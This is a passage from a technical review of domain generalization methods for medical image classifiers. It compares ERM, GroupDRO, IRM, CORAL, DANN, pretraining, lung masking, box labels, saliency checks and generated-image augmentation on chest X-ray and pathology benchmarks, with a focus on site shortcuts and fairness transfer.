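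$$\sum_e R_e(\theta) + \lambda \sum_{e<e'} \left( \lVert \mu_e - \mu_{e'} \rVert^2 + \lVert C_e - C_{e'} \rVert_F^2 \right)$$

DANN (domain-adversarial neural network) trains a second network, the adversary $D$, to name the site from the features. The main network learns to detect the disease while making the adversary fail:

$$\min_\theta \max_D \; \sum_e R_e(\theta) - \lambda L_{\text{site}}(\theta, D)$$

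Here $L_{\text{site}}$ is the adversary's loss. If the adversary predicts the site no better than chance, it has found no site signature in the features, although a stronger adversary might still find one.

### What the rules do to a hospital shortcut

The two networks in the invented example can't read lungs. One predicts the overall prevalence for every image, and the other recognises the hospital and predicts its prevalence (0.40 at A, 0.10 at B). The table shows the calculated quantities each algorithm uses to choose between them. The CORAL and DANN calculations are based on the assumption that the second network has a single feature, which is 1 at A and 0 at B.

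| Quantity | Ignores the hospital | Uses the hospital | Network it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM: average loss | 0.56 | 0.50 | Uses the hospital |
| GroupDRO: loss at the worse hospital | 0.73 | 0.67 | Uses the hospital |
| IRM: penalty | 0.054 | 0 | Uses the hospital |
| VREx: variance of the losses | 0.027 | 0.030 | Ignores it |
| CORAL: difference in features | 0 | 1 | Ignores it |
| DANN: adversary's loss (higher is better) | 0.69 | 0 | Ignores it |

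The shortcut lowers the loss at both hospitals, so GroupDRO does not discourage it. IRM's penalty is zero because the hospital cue is the same for all of a hospital's images and the model's output already equals that hospital's true rate. VREx's penalty is lower for a model that ignores the hospital, but $\lambda$ would have to exceed about 40 for this to outweigh the benefit of the shortcut. These methods are better suited to cues that vary among one hospital's patients, such as a bedside view that is more strongly associated with pneumonia at one hospital than at another.

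CORAL and DANN penalise the hospital cue, but they can also penalise features that indicate disease. A perfect pneumonia detector would flag 40% of A's images and 10% of B's, so CORAL would push its features at the two hospitals closer together. With 100 images from each hospital, an adversary given only the detector's outputs could identify the hospital correctly for 130 of the 200 by guessing A for every diseased image and B for every healthy one. DANN would therefore remove some of the information about the disease. A variant called C-DANN avoids this by matching the features of diseased and healthy images separately. Balancing the hospitals' disease prevalences first should also help.

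### Training in the United States and testing in Spain

Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues compared eight algorithms, including ERM but not DANN, on chest radiographs. They trained on MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, kept NIH as a possible site for choosing settings, and tested on PadChest. They chose PadChest because it was the only collection from outside the United States and because earlier work had found it the hardest to transfer to.

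The network was a DenseNet-121. For each algorithm, the team tried ten random combinations of settings, kept the one with the best AUC on the selection data, and repeated the whole procedure five times. They did this for a network that predicts eight labels together and for one that predicts only pneumonia. The table gives the average AUC on PadChest for settings chosen on the training collections and for settings chosen on NIH.

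| Training method | Eight labels, chosen on training sites | Eight labels, chosen on NIH | Pneumonia, chosen on training sites | Pneumonia, chosen on NIH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.862 | 0.845 | 0.718 | 0.697 |
| GroupDRO | 0.856 | 0.860 | 0.725 | 0.730 |
| IRM | 0.857 | 0.846 | 0.711 | 0.693 |
| VREx | 0.846 | 0.844 | 0.719 | 0.712 |
| RVP | 0.847 | 0.838 | 0.727 | 0.725 |
| IGA | 0.794 | 0.780 | 0.639 | 0.643 |
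| CORAL | 0.855 | 0.850 | 0.756 | 0.735 |
| MLDG | 0.803 | 0.805 | 0.600 | 0.578 |
| ERM trained on PadChest | 0.894 | 0.894 | 0.841 | 0.841 |

IGA aligns the training gradients from different sites, and MLDG simulates the move to a new site during training. Both did much worse than plain training (ERM).

With eight labels, no algorithm beat the 0.862 that ERM reached when the team chose its settings on the training sites. GroupDRO beat ERM when they chose settings on NIH instead, but mainly because ERM's score fell. For pneumonia, CORAL scored 0.038 higher than ERM. That would close about a third of the gap between ERM and the model trained on PadChest, but ERM's scores had a standard deviation of 0.053 over the five repeats, so the lead is only about 1.6 standard errors. CORAL's scores varied much less, with a standard deviation of 0.007. If that difference in variation holds up over more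 repeats, it would matter to a team that can train only once.

The model trained at PadChest is only a rough target, because local shortcuts may have raised its internal score. It is still relevant to a hospital with enough labelled images to train its own model, and Zhang and colleagues point out that training a local model beat domain generalization in almost all cases.

The hospital shortcut in this test was also fairly weak. Pneumonia appears in 7.4% of the MIMIC-CXR images and 2.5% of the CheXpert images, so a model that identified only which collection an image came from would have an AUC of about 0.62 on the pooled data (calculated from the image counts), compared with 0.861 for the Mount Sinai and NIH mixture. Two training sites also provide little evidence about which features are stable across sites. Zhang and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that IRM fails unless the training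 sites cover the range of possible sites.

The stress test resampled the collections by sex to create a stronger shortcut. In that test, ERM's AUC for pneumonia at PadChest was 0.640. The best algorithm, CORAL, reached 0.653, and a model trained on PadChest reached 0.840. Choosing settings on NIH, where the shortcut was weaker, helped five of the eight algorithms and hurt three. VREx then had the highest AUC, 0.682.

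The ERM model also caught a larger share of pneumonia cases in men than in women, by 31 percentage points. MLDG cut the difference to 16 points, but its AUC was only 0.590. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the algorithms can't overcome shortcuts created in this way. This was a difficult test for them, because sex predicted pneumonia in the same direction at both training sites, and an algorithm that looks for patterns common to the training sites would find this one.

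### The same comparison on photographs and drawings

The radiograph results fit a pattern seen outside medicine. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a test platform whose first release had nine algorithms, including DANN, and seven image collections, none of them medical. In one collection, the "sites" are photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. The researchers held out one site at a time, trained on the rest, and tried 20 random combinations of settings for each algorithm. They repeated the entire study three times, which meant training 45,900 networks.

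With settings chosen on the training sites, ERM averaged 67.0% accuracy on the hidden sites, compared with 67.2% for CORAL, 66.4% for DANN, 66.0% for IRM and 65.5% for GroupDRO. No algorithm beat ERM's average by more than one point under any of the three ways of choosing settings.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's ERM also beat the best published results on the four collections where they made the comparison. On the collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, it reached 85.7%, against 84.5% for the best published algorithm. They attribute this to a larger network, random changes to the training images, and careful tuning. Some published gains over ERM may therefore have come from comparing a carefully tuned algorithm with a poorly tuned baseline. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't claim that the algorithms can never help, and they suggest images from different hospitals as a more realistic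 test.

### Lymph-node tissue from five hospitals

Camelyon17 is the most widely used test of that kind. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) adapted it in *WILDS* from microscope slides of lymph nodes from five hospitals. The task is to tell whether the centre of a small tissue patch contains breast cancer that has spread. Three hospitals supply 302,436 training patches, a fourth supplies 34,904 for validation, and a fifth supplies 85,054 for the test. *A Tool Bottleneck Framework for Clinically-Informed and Interpretable Medical Image Understanding* (2025) describes the fifth hospital as chosen for its distinct staining and visual style.

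Koh and colleagues reported these accuracies, in per cent:

| Algorithm | Training hospitals | Fourth hospital | Fifth hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 93.2 | 84.9 | 70.3 |
| GroupDRO | 93.7 | 85.5 | 68.4 |
| IRM | 91.6 | 86.2 | 64.2 |
| CORAL | 95.4 | 86.2 | 59.5 |

The scores at the fifth hospital had standard deviations of 6 to 8 points, so only CORAL's deficit looks clear. Adding some of the fifth hospital's data to the training set raised ERM's accuracy there from 71.0% to 82.9%. The column for the training hospitals overstates accuracy on new patients, because its patches come from the same 30 slides as the training patches.

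Camelyon17 poses a different problem from the pneumonia data. According to *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), the training and test sets each contain equal numbers of tumour and tumour-free patches. If that is also true within each training hospital, the hospital doesn't predict the label, so there is no hospital shortcut to remove. Koh and colleagues attribute most of the variation to differences in staining, and cite earlier work in which stain augmentation closed the gap.

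Recent results on the benchmark depend heavily on how each team trains its network. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) followed the original procedure, training a DenseNet-121 from scratch with ERM. Accuracy was 96.6% at the training hospitals but 78.7% and 67.3% at the two held-out ones. In *HypCBC* (2026), ERM reached 94.0% at the test hospital. Three methods that alter the training images scored between 92.7% and 94.1%, and the study's own method roughly matched the best. The 27-point gap between the ERM results of 67.3% and 94.0% is far larger than the gap between ERM and any other method in *HypCBC*. The most likely explanation is that *HypCBC* started from a better network.

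Domain generalization algorithms may still help small networks. *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling* (2026) used the same small convolutional network for every method, and its new algorithm had the highest accuracy at the held-out hospitals. But the method's inventors reported this result, and a better starting network might remove the advantage.

### Fairness that did not transfer

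Some teams use the same algorithms to stop a model from relying on a patient's age, sex or race. The groups are then groups of patients instead of hospitals, so GroupDRO concentrates on the patients the model does worst on, and DANN's adversary is trained to predict which group a patient belongs to. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* on four labels: pleural effusion, pneumothorax, an enlarged heart and "no finding". They trained 3,456 models on MIMIC-CXR, covering every combination of the four labels, four patient attributes (age, sex, race, and sex with race), six algorithms, 12 combinations of settings and three seeds.

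They measured fairness by the difference in error rates between groups. For a disease, the error rate was the share of cases the model missed. For "no finding", it was the share of ill patients the model called healthy. The ERM models had gaps as large as 30 percentage points between age groups. Models whose features revealed more about a patient's group also tended to have larger gaps, with correlations from 0.59 to 0.82 in the five examples the study reports. On new MIMIC-CXR patients, GroupDRO and DANN could close the gap in missed cases of enlarged heart between the oldest and youngest adults while keeping a similar AUC.

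The team then tested the models on five other chest X-ray collections. Models with a higher AUC on MIMIC-CXR also tended to have a higher AUC elsewhere, but fairness didn't transfer as reliably. In 5 of the 16 combinations of label and attribute, the correlation between the fairness gap on MIMIC-CXR and the gap elsewhere was negative, so models that were fairer on MIMIC-CXR tended to be less fair on the other collections. In three more, the correlation was positive but below 0.5. The correlations ranged from 0.98 for effusion and age to −0.50 for pneumothorax and the combination of sex and race.

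A model that is fair at one hospital can be unfair at another. For example, an ERM model trained on CheXpert to predict "no finding" wrongly cleared ill men and ill women at almost the same rate on that dataset. On MIMIC-CXR, the rate rose by 0.8 points for men and 3.9 points for women. Nobody could have predicted this from the CheXpert results, because the change of hospital affected the two groups differently.

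DANN had the lowest average fairness gap on outside data, across 42 combinations of collection, label and attribute. The gap measures differences in error rates between patient groups, not AUC, so this result doesn't show that DANN detects disease better at a new hospital. The reported P value for DANN's lead over ERM, about $10^{-117}$, exaggerates the certainty. A rank test on 42 results per algorithm can't produce a number that small, so the test probably compared the 1,000 bootstrap resamples. In that case, drawing more resamples would shrink the P value without adding evidence.

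For "no finding", fairer models, with smaller gaps in error rates between groups, had larger gaps in calibration. The correlation between the two gaps was −0.85 for age. The fairer models also had worse average precision, which depends on how many of a model's alarms are correct.

### Choosing a model without images from the new hospital

Every algorithm has settings, such as $\lambda$, and training produces many versions of a network. Someone has to choose one version without data from the hospital where the model will be used. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that an algorithm without a rule for making this choice is incomplete.

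The researchers demonstrated the problem with Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with artificial colours. Colour predicts the label in training, but the link reverses at the test site. With settings chosen on the training sites, ERM scored 52.0% and IRM 51.8%, close to guessing. With settings chosen on data from the test site, ERM scored 58.5% and IRM 70.2%. Nearly all of IRM's apparent advantage therefore came from using test-site data to choose the settings. Zhang and colleagues got a similar result on the same kind of data.

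The simplest method that doesn't use data from the unseen hospital is to hold back some images from each training site and choose the model that does best on them. However, like any internal test, this doesn't reward a model for ignoring a shortcut. A large $\lambda$ usually lowers the score at the training sites, so this method tends to select a small one, which makes the algorithm close to ERM. This may be one reason so many of the algorithms tie with ERM.

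Another method leaves out one training site at a time and chooses the settings that do best, on average, on the site left out. This resembles the real task more closely, but it did worse in DomainBed, where ERM's average accuracy fell from 67.0% to 63.8%, mostly because of Colored MNIST. It also means training on fewer sites. With only two training hospitals, leaving one out would leave the algorithm a single site and no other to compare it with.

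A separate validation hospital can make a large difference, depending on which hospital it is. In Zhang and colleagues' intensive care test, the added column's link with the outcome reversed at the test site. When the team chose the settings on the training regions, ERM had an AUC of 0.305 and the best algorithm had 0.400. When they chose the settings on a region where the column carried no information, ERM reached 0.678, a gain about four times as large as the one from changing the algorithm.

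A poorly chosen validation hospital can lead a team to pick the wrong algorithm. On Camelyon17, CORAL and IRM beat ERM by 1.3 points at the fourth hospital, but a team that chose either one on that basis would have lost 6 to 11 points at the fifth.

Yang and colleagues compared eight rules for choosing a fair model using only MIMIC-CXR data. They first discarded models whose AUC fell too far below that of the best ERM model. Among the rest, choosing the model whose features contained the least information about the patient's group gave smaller fairness gaps on other datasets, on average, than choosing the model with the smallest gap on MIMIC-CXR. A similar rule for hospitals would choose the model whose features contain the least information about the site, but Yang and colleagues didn't test that. It would also need the AUC safeguard, because the features of a network that has learned nothing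 contain no information about the site.

### Larger pretrained networks

If no algorithm reliably beats ERM, a team might do better to improve the network that ERM starts from. Azizi, Culp and colleagues (2022), in *Robust and Efficient Medical Imaging with Self-Supervision*, tested this at Google with a training method called REMEDIS:

1. Start with a network trained on JFT, a collection of about 300 million labelled everyday images.
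2. Continue training on medical images without labels. The method makes two altered copies of each image and trains the network to give them similar features, and to give other images different ones.
3. Train on labelled medical images in the ordinary way.

The baseline below is a network that started from ImageNet weights and skipped the second step. All external scores come from models that were not trained on data from the outside site.

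| Task | Training site and external site | ImageNet start: internal and external AUC | REMEDIS: internal and external AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray findings | CheXpert, NIH | 0.818, 0.786 | 0.833, 0.798 |
| Cancer in lymph nodes | CAMELYON16, Graz (Austria) | 0.856, 0.757 | 0.954, 0.876 |
| Breast cancer on mammograms | UK, US | 0.852, 0.700 | 0.870, 0.725 |
| Swelling of the retina | Thailand, Australia | 0.887, 0.685 | 0.902, 0.731 |

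The external AUC rose in all four tasks, by 0.012 for the chest X-rays and 0.119 for the lymph nodes. The lymph-node gain is impressive because the training slides showed breast cancer and the external slides showed colorectal cancer. In its second step, the method learned from unlabelled tissue from 32 cancer types.

Most of the gain seems to come from a better network rather than from removing shortcuts, because the internal AUC also rose and the generalization gap for chest X-rays didn't shrink (0.032 before and 0.035 after). The gap for lymph nodes did shrink, from 0.099 to 0.078. The size of the first pretraining dataset mattered little for chest X-rays, where pretraining on JFT without the medical step gave an external AUC of 0.785, no better than ImageNet.

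The second step could in principle weaken or strengthen the network's use of a site signature. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe random changes to images as a way to remove features, so if the altered copies differ in the same ways as images from different hospitals, the network learns to ignore those differences. But both copies come from the same hospital, so any signature that remains after the changes helps the network match them.

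Pretraining reduces the need for local data but doesn't eliminate it. Training on all the labelled NIH images improved the REMEDIS chest X-ray model from 0.798 to 0.835. Azizi and colleagues estimate that the model reached the lower end of clinicians' performance with 1,179 labelled NIH images, while the ImageNet-based model needed 11,959.

The pretraining study did not run any domain generalization algorithms, so it can't show directly that pretraining beats them. On chest X-rays, the gain from pretraining is about the size of the differences between ERM and the better algorithms in Zhang and colleagues' eight-label test. The case for pretraining is stronger on tissue slides, because the gain was ten times as large and the best recent Camelyon17 scores for ERM are far above the original ones.

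Models built on large pretrained networks still behave differently across hospitals. *PRISM* (2026) tested eight such networks for tissue slides, known as foundation models, on all 20 ordered pairs of Camelyon17 hospitals, training at one hospital and testing at the other. Calibration depended mostly on the test hospital, so a hospital would need to check calibration on its own slides whichever of these models it used.

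Foundation models can also have large demographic gaps. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* tested one on chest X-rays from five collections and found that its gaps in diagnostic accuracy between patient groups were consistently larger than those of board-certified radiologists. The model missed disease more often in women, younger patients and Black patients, and its features predicted a patient's race far more accurately than radiologists could.

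## Do lung masks, region labels and edited images help at new sites?

Domain generalization algorithms use the name of each training hospital but no medical knowledge. Radiologists know where each disease appears on a radiograph, so a team can cut away the rest of the image or mark the diseased area for the network during training. Newer methods use image generators to add a disease to a radiograph while leaving most of the image unchanged.

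### Cropping and masking the lungs

*Improving Classification Model Performance on Chest X-Rays through Lung Segmentation* (2022) describes the usual way to crop, applied to COVIDx:

1. Run a segmentation network, which decides for each pixel whether it shows lung, on every radiograph.
2. Draw a rectangle around the lungs.
3. Cut the image down to that rectangle.
4. Train the classifier on the cropped images.

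Masking removes everything outside the outline of the lungs, including most of the markers, arrows and printed text that DeGrave and colleagues found to affect COVID-19 predictions. The developers of one chest X-ray tool masked the lungs for this reason, and *A Prospective Observational Study to Investigate Performance* (2021) reports on that tool at 12 US hospitals.

In *Are Data Augmentation and Segmentation Always Necessary?*, Swaraj, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) reviewed heat maps with medical experts and concluded from them that COVID-19 detectors need lung masks. About 95% of the COVID-19 alarms from their own masked system were correct (precision 95.21%), but this was an internal test on a random split of their images.

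Masking also leaves cues inside the lungs, such as contrast and sharpness. Dack and Dai's network could still identify a radiograph's source from little more than the lungs and heart.

Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024), in *Mask of truth*, measured how masking training images affects AUC on outside data. They trained DenseNet-121 networks to detect five findings on PadChest, using full images, the lungs alone, or images with the lungs removed. They then tested all the networks on 22,004 full images from NIH. The table gives the AUCs on NIH, and the last column is a calculated average.

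| Training images | Atelectasis | Cardiomegaly | Effusion | Pneumonia | Pneumothorax | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full image | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Rectangle around the lungs | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| Lungs only, along their outline | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Lungs removed, along their outline | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
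| Rectangle removed | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

Masking lowered the outside score for every finding except pneumothorax, where it raised the score significantly. The test put masking at a disadvantage, though, because the networks trained on masked images were tested on full ones, which they had never seen. A hospital that used a masked classifier would mask its own images too. The masks also removed signs of disease. The heart lies between the lungs and pleural fluid collects around them, and the tight outline lowered scores most for cardiomegaly and effusion. The rectangular mask, which keeps the heart, recovered much of that loss.

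Networks could predict pneumonia to some extent from the area outside the lungs in PadChest images. When trained and tested on images with the lung rectangle removed, they reached an AUC of at least 0.74, whereas a simple classifier given only birth year, sex and X-ray view scored 0.60. A radiology resident looking at images without lungs found only 2 of 35 cases, so the networks were probably not using signs that a doctor would recognise.

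Masks can even introduce a new shortcut. Sourget and colleagues repeated the experiment on photographs of the back of the eye. Doctors look for glaucoma in the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. Keeping only the disc raised the internal AUC from 0.68 to 0.78. On full images from an outside collection, the network trained on discs scored 0.53, while the one trained on full images scored 0.65. The mask's outline shows the disc's size, which does not indicate glaucoma by itself. When the team slightly enlarged the masks in one group of patients, the network separated the groups perfectly.

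### Penalising a network for looking elsewhere

A team can also keep the full image and use the mask only during training, to discourage the network from relying on anything outside the mask. The hospital then doesn't need to supply masks. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, tested several ways of doing this and checked whether the networks that relied on the right region also scored well.

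GradMask penalises saliency outside the mask. Let $m$ be 1 for pixels inside the marked region and 0 elsewhere, and let $\hat y_0$ and $\hat y_1$ be the network's outputs for "healthy" and "diseased". The loss is

$$L = L_{\text{clf}} + \lambda \left\lVert \frac{\partial\, |\hat y_0 - \hat y_1|}{\partial x}\,(1-m) \right\rVert_2$$

where $L_{\text{clf}}$ is the ordinary classification loss. The derivative measures how much a small change to each pixel would move the two outputs apart or together, and the factor $(1-m)$ keeps only the pixels outside the region. A related method, RRR ("right for the right reasons"), uses a similar penalty.

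ActDiff compares two versions of the image. In $x_{\text{masked}}$, the pixels outside the region are in random order. The network has to produce similar features $o$ for both:

$$L = L_{\text{clf}} + \lambda \left\lVert o(x_{\text{masked}}) - o(x) \right\rVert_2$$

An adversarial method has the same purpose but uses a second network trained to distinguish the two versions. The simplest method is to train only on the shuffled versions.

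Viviano and colleagues first tested the methods on artificial images. The label depended on whether an image contained one cross or two, but during training a small square in one corner also indicated the label. At test time the square was in the wrong corner. Without corrections, the model had an AUC of 0. The corrections raised the AUC and, in most cases, moved the saliency maps away from the square.

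They then built two stress tests from radiographs. The first tested detection of cardiomegaly on a mix of PadChest and NIH images. In training, 90% of the diseased images came from PadChest, and the test set reversed this link. The mask was a circle that excluded the image's edges. The second tested detection of pneumonia and linked the disease to the direction of the X-ray beam. Its masks were boxes that marked the pneumonia. In the table, overlap is the area shared by the marked region and the most important pixels, divided by the total area they cover, so 1 is a perfect match. All figures are averages over ten training runs.

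| Training method | Cardiomegaly: AUC | Cardiomegaly: overlap | Pneumonia: AUC | Pneumonia: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Shuffled images only | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.05 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| RRR | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.05 |

Better-looking maps did not reliably go with better scores. For cardiomegaly, the method with the highest AUC barely improved the maps. For pneumonia, ActDiff raised the AUC by 0.48 while its maps matched the radiologists' boxes less well than those from plain training. Viviano and colleagues suggest this can happen because a network can build a detector from patterns inside the mask that then responds to similar patterns outside it. A cue such as contrast is also present inside the mask, where none of these penalties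 apply.

The gains should be discounted somewhat, because Viviano and colleagues chose their settings on validation images with the same reversed link as the test images, and both sites had supplied training data. The corrections could also hurt performance when there was no shortcut to remove. On balanced data, plain training reached 0.93 for cardiomegaly and 0.76 for pneumonia, while ActDiff reached only 0.63 and 0.60.

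### Boxes around the disease

A team can train the network to locate disease as well as detect it, instead of adding a penalty. This requires radiologists to draw a box around every lesion. *Rethinking Annotation Granularity for Overcoming Shortcuts in Deep Learning-based Radiograph Diagnosis* compared this approach with ordinary yes-or-no labels for nine diseases, using 34,501 radiographs from one institution. Two radiologists labelled each image, and a senior colleague settled disagreements about the boxes.

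The network with yes-or-no labels was a DenseNet-121, as in CheXNet. The other was an object detector, which proposes boxes and gives each a probability for each disease. Its score for the whole image was the highest probability among the boxes. On the internal test, the two did not differ significantly when both had at least 40% of the training images, but their AUCs differed at two outside sites.

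| Outside site | Finding | Yes-or-no labels | Boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | Nodule or mass | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| NIH | Pneumothorax | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| NIH | Fracture | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| PadChest | Fracture | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| PadChest | Nodule | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| PadChest | Mass | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| PadChest | Pneumonia | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| PadChest | Tuberculosis | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| PadChest | Pneumothorax | 0.83 | 0.85 |
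| PadChest | Aortic calcification | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| PadChest | Cardiomegaly | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| PadChest | Pleural effusion | 0.95 | 0.94 |

The detector did significantly better on all three NIH findings and on the first four PadChest findings in the table. It was not significantly worse on any finding. The problem with yes-or-no labels is clearest for fractures, where the DenseNet-121 had an AUC of 0.93 on the internal test but performed at chance level at NIH.

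Box labels also helped more than extra images. Adding 179,919 CheXpert radiographs to the training data with yes-or-no labels lowered the AUC for nodules at PadChest from 0.66 to 0.55. A detector trained on only a fifth of the boxed images scored 0.73.

The boxes may not explain all of the detector's advantage, because the two networks had different designs and the detector received larger images (768 pixels across, against 512). The extra detail would help most with fractures and nodules, which are small. The two networks tied on internal data, which makes this explanation less likely, but only a comparison of both kinds of label on the same network would settle the question.

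This study also measured how well each network located disease, using 880 NIH radiographs with boxes drawn by a radiologist. For cardiomegaly, the location score rose from 0.08 with yes-or-no labels to 0.79 with boxes, yet the two networks had the same AUC for this condition at PadChest. For nodules, the location scores were almost equal (0.31 and 0.30), but the AUCs at PadChest differed by 0.12. As in the stress tests by Viviano and colleagues, location accuracy was only loosely related to performance at a new site. The detector still scored lower at outside sites than internally, and the team believes that it also used shortcuts, to a lesser degree.

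### Heat maps as a warning sign

A heat map might still help with a single patient, since a doctor who sees it highlight a shoulder could distrust that prediction. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* trained a DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer on NIH images and tested this idea on the outside sites, CheXpert and VinDr-CXR. Between 47% and 66% of the networks' alarms were false, so a reliable warning would have been useful.

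The researchers summarised each map by how strongly it concentrated on the chest:

$$E = \frac{\text{share of the map's total that lies in the chest}}{\text{share of the image that the chest covers}}$$

A map spread evenly over the picture has $E = 1$. An AUC measured how well $E$ separated correct alarms from false ones. The comparison was the network's own confidence, meaning how far its output lay beyond the alarm threshold. The table gives the DenseNet-121 results. Its last column shows the effect of adding $E$ to a warning rule based on confidence and on whether the network gave the same answer for a mirrored image.

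| Site | False alarms | AUC of $E$ | AUC of confidence | Change from adding $E$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 64% | 0.484 | 0.646 | +0.002 |
| CheXpert | 47% | 0.487 | 0.607 | −0.009 |
| VinDr-CXR | 57% | 0.618 | 0.685 | −0.023 |

The confidence intervals rule out a gain above 0.011 for either network at any site. At VinDr-CXR, in Vietnam, the heat maps made the warning rule worse because the link between map concentration and false alarms had reversed. Among NIH alarms with similar confidence, the false ones had slightly more concentrated maps, so the rule fitted there treated concentration as a sign of a false alarm. At VinDr-CXR, the correct alarms had the more concentrated maps. A check that a team calibrates at its own hospital may therefore be misleading at another.

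The mathematics of the DenseNet-121 maps explains part of this. The method, Grad-CAM, builds its map from the last layer of the network, a grid of $H$ by $W$ cells. Before the method discards the negative values, the map $M$ adds up to

$$\sum_{u,v} M(u,v) = HW\,(z - b)$$

where $z$ is the network's score for the disease and $b$ is a constant. The map only spreads the score out over the picture. A confident false alarm comes from strong evidence somewhere, and that evidence usually lies in the chest, as it does for a correct alarm.

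Confidence was more useful than map concentration for spotting false alarms. If the hospitals in Vietnam had kept only the more confident half of the alarms, the false share would have fallen from 57% to 42%, compared with 50% if they had kept the half with the most concentrated maps. Refitting the rule with local labels gave small gains for missed findings but did not make the maps useful for spotting false alarms. The study did not test how radiologists respond to the maps, and it measured only concentration on the chest, so some other property of a map could do better.

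### Editing a disease into a radiograph

Masks and boxes mark where a disease is. An image editor can change the disease itself, giving a network a pair of images that differ in little else. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2025) combines RoentGen, an existing image generator trained on MIMIC-CXR radiographs and their reports, with an existing general program for altering images from a text instruction. The user supplies a radiograph and a phrase such as "cardiomegaly", and the program adds noise to the image and then removes it step by step, guided by the phrase. Two readers judged 93% of 800 edited images realistic. For six of the requested findings, the editor added the finding in 89% to 99% of cases. The readers saw no real radiographs for comparison, which may have made these figures too favourable.

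The team used the editor to look for a shortcut other than the site signature, in which a model treats one disease as evidence for another. When they added a single finding to normal radiographs, all four public models they tested raised their scores for other findings. Part of that rise may be legitimate, because the editor often enlarged the heart when that wasn't requested.

To correct the shortcut, Cooke and colleagues generated 10,000 normal radiographs and edited each one to show various findings. They then trained a model on 136,000 of the resulting images combined with real ones from 20,000 NIH patients. The table compares this model with a public model trained only on real NIH images.

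| Finding | NIH (internal) | MIMIC-CXR | PadChest | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiomegaly | 0.93 → 0.96 | 0.76 → 0.81 | 0.89 → 0.91 | 0.74 → 0.81 |
| Edema | 0.77 → 0.96 | 0.69 → 0.77 | 0.78 → 0.81 | 0.72 → 0.77 |
| Pleural effusion | 0.89 → 0.94 | 0.82 → 0.88 | 0.84 → 0.85 | 0.83 → 0.86 |
| Pneumonia | 0.74 → 0.80 | 0.53 → 0.55 | 0.67 → 0.69 | 0.54 → 0.57 |
| Hernia | 0.88 → 0.99 | 0.68 → 0.89 | 0.80 → 0.91 | No label |
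| Mass | 0.83 → 0.89 | 0.63 → 0.61 | 0.86 → 0.85 | 0.58 → 0.59 |

The image generator was trained on MIMIC-CXR, so that dataset is not a fully external test. At the two sites that supplied no training data, nearly every score rose, but mostly by 0.01 to 0.05. The average gain at PadChest was 0.03, and hernia accounted for more than half of the total gain there. The average gain on the internal test was 0.08, so the generalization gap grew even though the PadChest score improved.

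The edited images may not explain the whole difference, because another group had trained the public model separately on a different selection of patients. The edited images could also have introduced a new shortcut. Edema appears in 0.4% of the NIH images that the team used, but the team requested it in about 12% of the generated ones, so a network that can recognise generated images could use that to help predict edema.

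Cooke and colleagues report one overcorrection. Each edit had added a single disease, and the new model tended to underestimate one finding when another was present. That matters for very ill patients, who often have several at once. They suggest adding more than one finding to each image or recalibrating the model. A wider range of real images may help more than either. Ark+, one of the four public models, was trained on six real collections that did not include PadChest, and its average AUC on PadChest was 0.91, compared with 0.84 for the model trained with edited images.

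### Pretraining on generated radiographs

Moroianu, Bluethgen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models*, used generated images on a larger scale. Their generator, RoentGen-v2, produces an image from a sentence giving the patient's age, race and sex, followed by the radiologist's conclusions. The team trained it on about 68,000 MIMIC-CXR images with their reports. They rewrote each training report for both sexes and four racial or ethnic groups and generated an image for each version. Other networks checked that each image matched the requested age, race and sex, and the team discarded the 9.4% of requests that failed repeatedly, leaving 565,154 images.

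The baseline classifier started from ImageNet weights and trained on 66,000 real MIMIC-CXR images. Another version trained on the real and generated images together, and a third trained on the generated images first and then the real ones. The table gives the AUC, averaged over the findings at each site.

| Test site | Real images only | Real and generated mixed | Generated first, then real |
|---|---|---|---|
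| MIMIC-CXR (internal) | 0.772 | 0.770 | 0.798 |
| CheXpert | 0.700 | 0.730 | 0.732 |
| NIH | 0.661 | 0.696 | 0.726 |
| PadChest | 0.721 | 0.753 | 0.781 |
| VinDr-CXR | 0.641 | 0.641 | 0.683 |

Pretraining on generated images raised scores by 0.032 to 0.065 at all four outside sites and by 0.026 internally. The average gap between internal and outside scores shrank from 0.091 to about 0.068. Mixing generated and real images instead gave smaller gains, and none at VinDr-CXR. With pretraining, the model needed fewer than 10,000 real images to match the baseline trained on all 66,000.

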